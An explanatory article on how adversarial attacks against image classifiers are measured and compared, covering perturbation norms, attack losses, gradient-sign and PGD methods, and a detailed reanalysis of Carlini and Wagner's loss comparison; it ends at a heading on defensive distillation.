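# How adversarial attacks are measured and compared: perturbation size, attack losses and gradient-descent variants

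## What is measured when two attacks are compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. Most viewers would never notice the changes, but the network gives the new picture a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they made a network called AlexNet label several photographs as an ostrich. Researchers call a procedure for finding such changes an adversarial attack, and they mostly use attacks to test how robust a model is.

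Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain that these comparisons use different models, metrics and amounts of computation. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, and a few datasets recur: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

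An attack on a model f adds a perturbation δ to an input x whose correct label is y. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give essentially this definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and note that papers disagree on whether the model must have classified x correctly. For images, every value of x + δ must also stay within the valid pixel range.

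The definition in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) also requires that a person still give the changed input its original label. In practice, the distance limit replaces this human judgment, on the assumption that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label. Experiments on people are needed to test how well this substitution works.

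### Four measures of a change

To a model, an image is a list of n numbers, and so is a perturbation. Attack research measures its size almost entirely with the Lp norms:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of positions i where δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1 and L2 are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0, the number of changed values, is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but leaves that number the same.

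Szegedy and colleagues used L2 without giving a particular reason. They wanted the closest image that the network would label differently, and Euclidean distance is the default way to measure closeness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for L∞ a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per value, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. If no value changes by more than that, a sensible classifier should not change its answer, however many values change at once.

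That is a good reason to use L∞ at very small budgets, but it doesn't justify the budgets people later used. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) list the customary L∞ budgets as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST. They could find no stated reasons for these values. Goodfellow and colleagues needed a second argument to justify 0.25 on MNIST, which was that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after changes of that size.

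Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, preferred to change few features and let each change be large, which amounts to measuring perturbation size by L0. This was partly because a malware file is harder to perturb than an image, so an attacker would want to change as little of it as possible. Their attack on MNIST set selected pixels to full brightness and needed to change 32 of the 784 on average.

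Two attacks on a single CIFAR-10 image show how much the measures can differ. The image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose one attack shifts every value by 8/255, a faint change across the whole picture, and the other turns a single black pixel white.

| Measure | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
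| L0, counting values | 3,072 | 3 |
| L0, counting pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The white pixel and the faint shift are almost the same size in L2. The white pixel is about 32 times as large as the faint shift in L∞, but the faint shift is larger by roughly the same factor in L1. Which attack made the smaller change therefore depends on the norm.

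The example also shows that a budget in one norm can contain a budget in another. On this image, a perturbation with an L∞ size of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, which the uniform shift reaches. An L2 budget of 1.74 therefore permits every perturbation that the L∞ budget permits, as well as the white pixel and many others. A perfect attack with the L2 budget would succeed at least as often as any attack with the L∞ budget, so a higher success rate would not be evidence of a better design.

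### Scales, channels and averages

Even within one norm, two papers can report the same ε for perturbations of different sizes, most often because they scale pixel values differently. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) test an MNIST model at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031, about a tenth of the MNIST budget.

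Some preprocessing makes perturbation sizes even harder to compare. Goodfellow and colleagues use ε = 0.007 for an ImageNet network, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be 0.004. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to data rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so converting it to pixel steps requires the preprocessing code.

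*Foolbox*, a software library of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), handles differences in input scale by dividing every value by the width of the allowed range before measuring anything. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) states that all its numbers are on the 0–1 scale.

For colour images, L0 depends on whether pixels or individual channel values are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changed, since they see no reason to let an attacker alter one colour plane but not another. The formula in *Foolbox* counts each channel value separately. The white pixel above scores 1 by the first rule and 3 by the second, but an attack that alters only the red channel scores the same under both, so no constant factor converts one count to the other.

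Some papers average over the n pixels when they report L2 distortion, and others do not. Szegedy and colleagues report the root mean square change per pixel, √(Σδᵢ²/n), and *Foolbox* reported the mean squared error, Σδᵢ²/n. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 as "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula does not divide by n. For one of the small MNIST networks, Szegedy and colleagues give an average distortion of 0.058. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so this corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. A reader who took 0.058 for the L2 distance would underestimate it by a factor of 28.

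Squaring distances before averaging them can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one attack needs L2 distances of 1 and 3 on two images, and another needs 2.1 on both. The first has the smaller mean distance (2 against 2.1), but the second has the smaller mean squared distance (4.41 against 5).

### Two problems an attack can solve

An attacker wants both a confident misclassification and a small perturbation, but there is a trade-off between them. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into two families according to which of these goals the attack treats as a constraint.

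| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises | the largest attack loss L(x + δ, y) | the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ |
| Subject to | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε | f(x + δ) ≠ y |
| Pixel range | every value of x + δ between 0 and 1 | every value of x + δ between 0 and 1 |
| One run gives | success or failure at one ε | a distance |
| Usual score | share of inputs broken at ε | mean or median distance |

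Mądry and colleagues work on the fixed-budget problem. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem, in a version where the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should output. Each problem corresponds to a different definition of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues state both. The first is the worst loss within the budget, averaged over inputs, and the second is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example.

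When f is a deep network, neither problem has a closed-form solution, and the true optimum is usually infeasible to compute. Every practical attack approximates the optimum, which is why there are so many attacks to compare.

### Putting a slope on misclassification

An image is either misclassified or not, and a small change to one pixel almost never changes its label. The label alone therefore cannot be used to tell which changes bring the image closer to misclassification, so attacks optimise a smooth substitute, the attack loss.

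The ingredients come from the network's last layers. For each class the network computes a raw score, called a logit; write zⱼ for the logit of class j. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

where C is the number of classes. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest p. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is −log p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the cross-entropy is 0.41. Training lowers this number by adjusting the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the number by adjusting the image.

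Cross-entropy is only loosely related to misclassification. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct class and 0.35 and 0.25 to the other two, its prediction is correct and the loss is 0.92. If it instead assigns 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 to one of the others, its prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore select a correctly classified input over a misclassified one. This is one reason to use margin losses, which compare the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

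The attacks so far have been untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for a chosen class t, so it lowers −log p_t instead of raising −log p_y. Hitting a particular class is harder than missing the right one, so targeted and untargeted success rates are not directly comparable. Targeted success rates also depend on which class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report an average case, with the target picked at random, a best case, with the easiest wrong class, and a worst case, with the hardest.

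They also remark that an untargeted attack approximates running a targeted attack at every class and keeping the closest result, with less computation but often less accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat targets only as a way to steer an untargeted search, since any misclassification found on the way is still valid.

### One gradient step, then many

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of n slopes, one for each value, which give the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. One forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass computes all the slopes together. Write g for the gradient. For a small δ the loss changes by approximately

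g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when each term is as large as it can be on its own: δᵢ = ε where the slope is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. How steep a slope is makes no difference, only its sign. This gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues,

x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

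and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

Other norms call for other steps. An L2 budget is shared among all the values, so it pays to spend it in proportion to the slopes: δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂. Under L1 the best linear step puts the entire budget on the one value with the steepest slope. (All of this is before the pixel range gets in the way.)

For an input with three values and slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, an L∞ budget of 0.03 gives the step (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) and a predicted gain of 0.024. An L2 step of the same Euclidean length would be about (0.047, −0.019, 0.009) and would gain more, 0.028, but its first value would exceed the L∞ limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a variant of the fast method that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. It also describes clipping the result to the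 valid pixel range.

If the model is linear, the approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a logistic regression model that distinguishes threes from sevens in MNIST. The sign step at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also use the linear case to explain why tiny changes suffice. With n weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the model's output by εmn, so its effect grows with the number of pixels while its L∞ size stays at ε.

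A deep network is not linear, and its gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and looking again after each. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, for an L∞ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move by α · sign(g), where the step size α is smaller than ε.
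4. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the allowed interval, and clip it to the pixel range.
5. Return to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds.

For L2, the step becomes α·g/‖g‖₂, and the projection multiplies the whole perturbation δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it performs descent on the negative of the loss.

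Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks against the same two models. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps. The MNIST results, at ε = 0.3, cover more attack settings. The query column below counts one forward and one backward pass for every step.

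| Attack on the MNIST model | Steps | Random starts | Queries per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | – | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

Every row uses the same model, norm and budget. Only the effort of the attack varies, and this changes the measured accuracy by six points. Some of the difference may arise because the main MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a value by at most 0.4, while the allowed interval is 0.6 wide. A value that starts near the wrong end therefore cannot reach the other end.

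Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they noted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. For several years, the conjecture made PGD the default attack to compare against. But it concerns how high one particular loss can get, which, as the three-class example showed, is not quite the same as how many labels an attack can flip.

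### Success rates, medians and curves

The results of a fixed-budget attack on individual images are usually combined into a success rate at ε. Cinà and colleagues define this as the share of all test inputs for which the attack's adversarial example lies within distance ε, so robust accuracy is 1 minus that share. Under this definition, an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a success at distance zero.

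Other papers leave out images that the model already misclassifies, which can noticeably change the attack's success rate. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model falls from 87.3% to 45.8% under attack. The attack's success rate is 54.2% over all test images, but 47.5% (41.5 out of 87.3) over the images the model originally classified correctly, assuming that the images already misclassified stay misclassified. Robust accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it is always measured over the full test set.

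Papernot and colleagues report success as a share of attempts. They aimed each of 30,000 digits at all nine wrong classes, which makes 270,000 attempts, and 97.1% of these succeeded. The average share of pixels changed was 4.44% over all attempts and 4.02% over the successful ones. The second average makes an attack look better when it fails on hard images, because those images are left out.

Minimum-norm attacks are compared by the mean or median size of the perturbations they find. The median is the perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs. A few very large perturbations or failed attacks don't skew the median, but it also doesn't reflect them at all.

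Success rate and median distance can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose that on five images attack A finds distances of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 (in units of 1/255), and attack B finds 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A has the smaller median, 2 against 2.5, but at a budget of 3, B succeeds on all five images and A on only three. At a budget of 2, A has the higher success rate, with three images against one.

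The remedy is to report every budget at once. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε:

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs whose distance d(x) is greater than ε.

A robustness curve plots a model's accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as the budget grows. The curve shows the attack's success rate at any budget and the median perturbation size needed to succeed. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed such curves as a replacement for single-threshold scores, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used them for both attacks and defences. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, which is enough to draw the whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to be run again at each ε.

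Risse and colleagues showed that the curves do cross in practice by attacking publicly available CIFAR-10 models at three L∞ budgets. Of the four robustly trained models, one trained on attacked images (adversarial training) had the lowest error at 1/255, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest error, 92%, while a model trained with a provable bound on the loss had the lowest, 73%. All three budgets are within the range that papers use. Yet of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget. As recently as July 2026, Scionis and colleagues wrote that current benchmarks evaluate models at one arbitrary budget ε.

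### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of size d that changes the model's label, then an adversarial example exists at distance d, and anyone can check it by running the model once. So d is an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If the attack finds no such perturbation, the model may be robust or the attack may have searched badly, and the output looks the same in both cases.

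The bound carries over to the whole curve. Put an attack's distances in place of the true ones and some inputs will count as surviving at budgets where they would in fact fall, never the reverse. The measured robust accuracy therefore lies on or above the true value at every ε. (Risse and colleagues plot error in place of accuracy, so their measured curves lie below the true ones.)

When two attacks are run on the same model, images and norm, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy gives the closer estimate of the model's true robust accuracy, provided its perturbations stay within the budget and the pixel range. Comparing models is riskier, because a model can look robust only because the attack used works poorly on it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images made with the fast gradient sign method, and its error rate on new images made the same way fell from 89.4% to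 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks with the same method and found that, at large budgets, they had no robustness to PGD.

Gradient masking can be part of the explanation. Adversarial examples still exist near the image, but the local gradient no longer points towards them. Carlini and colleagues warn that the fast gradient sign method was never meant to be a strong test, and that a weak form of adversarial training can defeat it by masking the gradient.

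A lower bound on the smallest perturbation requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but note that proof methods often work only on networks designed for them, and that a proof covers only the inputs it was carried out on. Most evaluators have to rely on the upper bound and look for signs that it is loose.

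One sign that an attack is failing is that the classifier's accuracy does not fall to zero as the perturbation limit ε grows. On a 0–1 scale, an attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, where the attack must have been failing.

Without a proof, one can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image, as Rauber and colleagues recommend. This has to be done image by image. If one attack breaks only the first fifty of a hundred images and another breaks only the last fifty, the measured robust accuracy is 50% with either attack alone, but the true figure is zero because every image can be broken.

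## Carlini and Wagner's test of seven attack losses

Many differentiable functions can stand in for misclassification as an attack's loss. Before 2016, attacks mostly used cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner then made the first systematic comparison of attack losses. They tested seven losses against the same model with the same optimiser, and used the best one to build attacks for three norms. Nearly all their attacks are targeted minimum-norm attacks. Carlini's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), reprints the comparison with its full results.

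### Trading distance against loss

The comparison starts from the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which researchers call L-BFGS after its optimisation algorithm. The attacker wants the smallest δ for which the network outputs the target class t. An optimiser can't easily handle that condition, so L-BFGS drops it and minimises a weighted sum:

c·‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

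The loss is usually the cross-entropy of the target class, and the weight c sets the trade-off between a smaller distance and a lower loss. The right c varies from image to image and isn't known in advance, so the attack solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c and keeps the closest image that has the target label.

Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the other term and minimise

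‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ),

where f is a function meant to be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. Here a larger c pushes the image harder towards the target class, whereas in the L-BFGS formula it pulls the image back towards the original. (Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum c that produces the target label. That fits the second formula better than their own, in which the largest successful c should give the closest image.)

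A one-dimensional example shows what c does. Suppose the target's logit trails the leading logit by 4, and each unit of distance d closes the gap by 2, so the label changes at d = 2. Let f be the remaining gap, or zero once the target leads. Up to d = 2, the attack minimises d² + c·(4 − 2d), which is smallest at d = c for any c up to 2. The attack therefore stops halfway and fails with c = 1, and just succeeds with c = 2. With any larger c the minimum stays at d = 2, because f is zero from there on.

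On a real network, a large c makes the first gradient steps follow the steepest decrease in f and nearly ignore distance, so the search can settle on an adversarial example that is further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that works. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of that given by the best c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

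### The seven candidates

Write pⱼ for the probability of class j and zⱼ for its logit, as before. The cross-entropy candidate, f1, is −log p_t apart from a constant. The logit margin, f6, is

f6 = max( (largest zᵢ among the classes other than t) − z_t, 0 ).

The table lists all seven, with the results for randomly chosen targets on MNIST. The means cover successful attacks only.

| Loss | What the attack lowers | Mean L2 figure | Success |
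|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy of the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | the target's shortfall behind the most probable other class, in probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | a smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | the target probability's shortfall below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | a logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | the target's shortfall behind the highest other class, in logits | 3.47 | 100% |
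| f7 | a smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The smoothed versions replace max(u, 0) with log(1 + exp(u)), which has no corner at zero.

Two of the printed formulas contain apparent errors. The formula for f1 has a minus sign in front of the cross-entropy, so minimising it would move the image away from the target. The formula for f5 is −log(2p_t − 2), which takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, since no probability exceeds 1. Deleting the "− 2" gives a usable loss that differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. With that correction, f5 should have performed like f1, but it did clearly better. It is therefore unclear from the formulas alone what Carlini and Wagner ran as f5.

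### Keeping pixel values valid

L-BFGS can keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 by itself. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable and uses a running average of past gradients. Adam has no built-in way to keep values within limits, so they tried three ways to enforce them.

*Projected descent* takes a step and then clips any value that has left the range. This can disturb Adam, because its running averages don't account for the clipping.

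*Clipped descent* clips pixel values only inside the loss function f, so the values themselves can move outside the allowed range. Once a value is well above 1, changing it slightly doesn't change the clipped image. The gradient of f with respect to that value is then zero, so the search may not lower it even when doing so would help.

*Change of variables* optimises a new number wᵢ for each pixel value and sets

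xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side stays between 0 and 1 and the attack can change w freely. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the range by a tiny amount. The substitution also makes pixel values change more slowly near 0 and 1. The slope of a pixel value v with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 at v = 0.01.

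### What the comparison found

Carlini and Wagner ran each of the 21 combinations of loss and pixel method on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, the attack took 20 steps of binary search over c and ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each step. If each iteration uses one forward and one backward pass, attacking one image with one target takes 400,000 queries, a hundred times as many as the longest PGD run in the previous section. Most of those iterations are a safety margin, since Adam reached 95% of its final quality within the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Plain gradient descent and descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but more slowly. The seven losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, so the published figures cover only MNIST.

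f2 has the lowest mean distance in the table, at 3.22 against 3.47 for f6. But that mean leaves out the 56% of instances on which f2 failed, which tend to be the hard cases.

The results for other targets show the bias clearly. As the targets get harder, f2's average distance falls from 4.55 with the easiest target for each image to 3.22 with random targets and 2.93 with the hardest, while its success rate drops from 80% to 44% to 18%. The averages for f6, which never fails, rise from 1.94 to 3.47 to 6.03, as expected for a harder task. A median that counted each failure as an infinite distance would avoid the problem. On random targets, f2's median would be infinite because it fails on more than half the instances.

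The cleanest comparison in the experiment is between f2 and f6, whose formulas are identical except that f2 uses probabilities and f6 uses logits. Switching to logits raises success from 44% to 100%. The same jump occurs between f3 and f7, the smoothed versions of these losses.

The evidence against cross-entropy is weaker. Carlini reports "a factor of three difference in quality" between the best and worst losses and names cross-entropy as the worst. In the full results, cross-entropy (f1) always succeeds, and its mean perturbation is between 18% and 34% larger than f6's, depending on the targets and the method used to keep pixels in range. The factor of three comes from f4, which averages 6.52 to f6's 2.18 with the easiest targets and clipped descent, where both always succeed.

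Even 18% to 34% may overstate the difference in distance, because the comparison of losses probably lists squared distances, which are what the attack minimises. Its figures for f6 are 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for the easiest, random and hardest targets, and their square roots are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46. Those roots are close to the mean distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that Carlini and Wagner report on MNIST for the finished L2 attack, which also uses f6. If the listed distances are squared, f1's disadvantage on random targets shrinks from 25% to about 12%.

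The pixel method mattered about as much as the choice between cross-entropy (f1) and f6. With random targets, f6 averaged 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with projected descent and 4.11 with clipped descent. Cross-entropy with projected descent also averaged 4.11, so a poor pixel method can cancel the advantage of the better loss. Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables, although projected descent did slightly better in this comparison.

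### Why probabilities make a poor guide

When one class's logit is far above the rest, a small change in any logit barely changes the softmax probabilities. For example, if there are only two classes and the correct class has a logit of 14 and the target 0, the target's probability is about 0.0000008. Raising the target's logit by 1 lowers f6 by 1 but lowers f2 by only about 0.000003.

Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. The attack needs a huge c to leave the flat part. Near the boundary, the slope is hundreds of thousands of times larger, so with the same c the attack loss far outweighs the distance term. For f4, the average c that worked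 was about a million.

Carlini gives the same explanation for cross-entropy and reports that f1's average slope was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. This explanation seems inconsistent with how a targeted attack works. The logarithm in −log p_t undoes the flattening, because the slope of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when p_t is near zero. A targeted cross-entropy attack should therefore start in almost the same direction as an attack using f6, and at almost the same rate.

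The slope does vanish if the attack instead raises −log p_y, the cross-entropy of the correct class. The slope is then p_y − 1, and p_y is close to 1 when the network is confident. This would account for both the stray minus sign and the tiny measured slope. But an attack on that loss can't aim at a random target, and f1 hit its targets every time. The measured gap between f1 and f6 is therefore still real, but the explanation properly applies only to untargeted attacks. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) deals with untargeted attacks and gives vanishing gradients as the reason for replacing cross-entropy.

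A different property of f6 also helps targeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, points out that the margin loss is zero once the target class wins, so from then on the attack minimises distance alone. Cross-entropy never reaches zero. In the one-dimensional example above, the two-class cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(4 − 2d)), and the minimum is exactly at the boundary, d = 2, when c = 4. With c = 40 the minimum moves out to about d = 3.2, while with f6 it would still be at 2. The result is therefore more sensitive to an error in c with cross-entropy than with f6.

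The margin loss also has a weakness, described in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025). Among the rival classes, only the one with the highest logit affects the gradient. A step that lowers that logit may raise another, and the next step may undo the first, so the search can oscillate. The paper suggests that this is why one kind of network layer, built from maxima and minima, resists the attack.

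### Three attacks built on the margin

For L2, Carlini and Wagner combine the change of variables with a slightly altered f6:

f = max( (largest zᵢ among the classes other than t) − z_t, −κ ).

With κ = 0 this is f6. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, which makes the misclassification more confident but puts the adversarial example farther from the original input. Because gradient descent can get stuck, the attack also starts from several random points, drawn from a ball whose radius is the smallest distance found so far. In an early version of the paper, these restarts reduced the distance by 12% on average.

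L0 counts changed pixels, so it moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack therefore works by elimination. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates how much each pixel's change helped lower f by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of f at that pixel. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freezes it, and repeats the process with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. Freezing the least-changed pixel instead is simpler, but that version changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

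The rival L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) from Papernot and colleagues, starts with no pixels changed and changes more as it goes. At each step it computes how each pixel affects each class and looks for pixels that raise the target class while lowering the sum of the others. Few single pixels do both, so it searches for pairs. For example, brightening one pixel might raise the target at a rate of 5 but also raise the others at 0.1, while brightening a second lowers the target at 0.5 and the others at 6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9.

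The L∞ norm is hard to minimize by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a gradient step on the norm reduces only the first. The second may grow past 0.50 on the next step, and the two can keep alternating this way. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all changes are below τ, they lower τ by a tenth and continue from the current solution.

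The next table gives mean distances for random targets. All attacks succeeded every time except where the table notes otherwise.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 |
| L0 | JSMA on probabilities | 45 | 110 |
| L0 | JSMA on logits | 56 | 58 |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 |
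| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.029 (51% success) |

The iterative gradient sign attack repeatedly takes small steps along the sign of the gradient within a perturbation budget ε, much like PGD without the random start. Carlini and Wagner turned it into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeded.

The gains are large for L0 and small for L∞. With the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the new L∞ attack's perturbations averaged 0.0092, larger than the 0.0078 for iterative gradient sign. This is an exception to the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones.

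For L2, the main competing attack was DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. Its average perturbation size was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner got their figures by attacking all nine wrong classes and keeping the easiest, so they ran nine full attacks per image to DeepFool's one.

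The early version of the paper also compared the L2 attack with L-BFGS. On MNIST, the mean distance was 1.51 for the L2 attack and 3.24 for L-BFGS. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.31 for the L2 attack and 3.13 for L-BFGS, which failed on 17% of images. Replacing cross-entropy with f6 under a common optimiser changed the MNIST figure by only 12% or 25%, depending on the interpretation. Most of the improvement over L-BFGS on MNIST therefore probably came from the optimiser, the search for c and the restarts.

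Carlini and Wagner recorded a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet without running it, because it needed too much computation. The network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three channels, so a search over all pairs of values would need about 2³⁶ operations, or roughly 70 billion, at every step. The 0% therefore doesn't show whether JSMA would find adversarial examples on ImageNet with enough computation.

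### Rounding to whole pixel values

The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image can store only multiples of 1/255. Saving an attack's result as an image therefore requires rounding, which can undo a very small perturbation.

On ImageNet with random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed images by an average distance of 0.96. If that change were spread evenly over the image's 268,203 values, each would move by about 0.0019, just under half the 1/255 step between pixel levels, and rounding would return every value to its original. Real perturbations are less even, so some changes survive, but the rounded image may no longer have the target label. The fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1 moves each value by about 25 steps, so rounding hardly matters, which helps explain why most earlier papers could ignore it.

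When rounding makes an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner search nearby valid images by changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed. All their success rates are for rounded images. Researchers who skip rounding can report distances that no stored image achieves, and this distorts comparisons more when the distances are smaller.

Carlini and Wagner also write that on ImageNet they can reach any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one step, or 0.0039. Their averages fit that claim only for the untargeted attack, where the average was 0.004. It was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or about two and a half steps, for the least likely class.

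### Breaking defensive distillation

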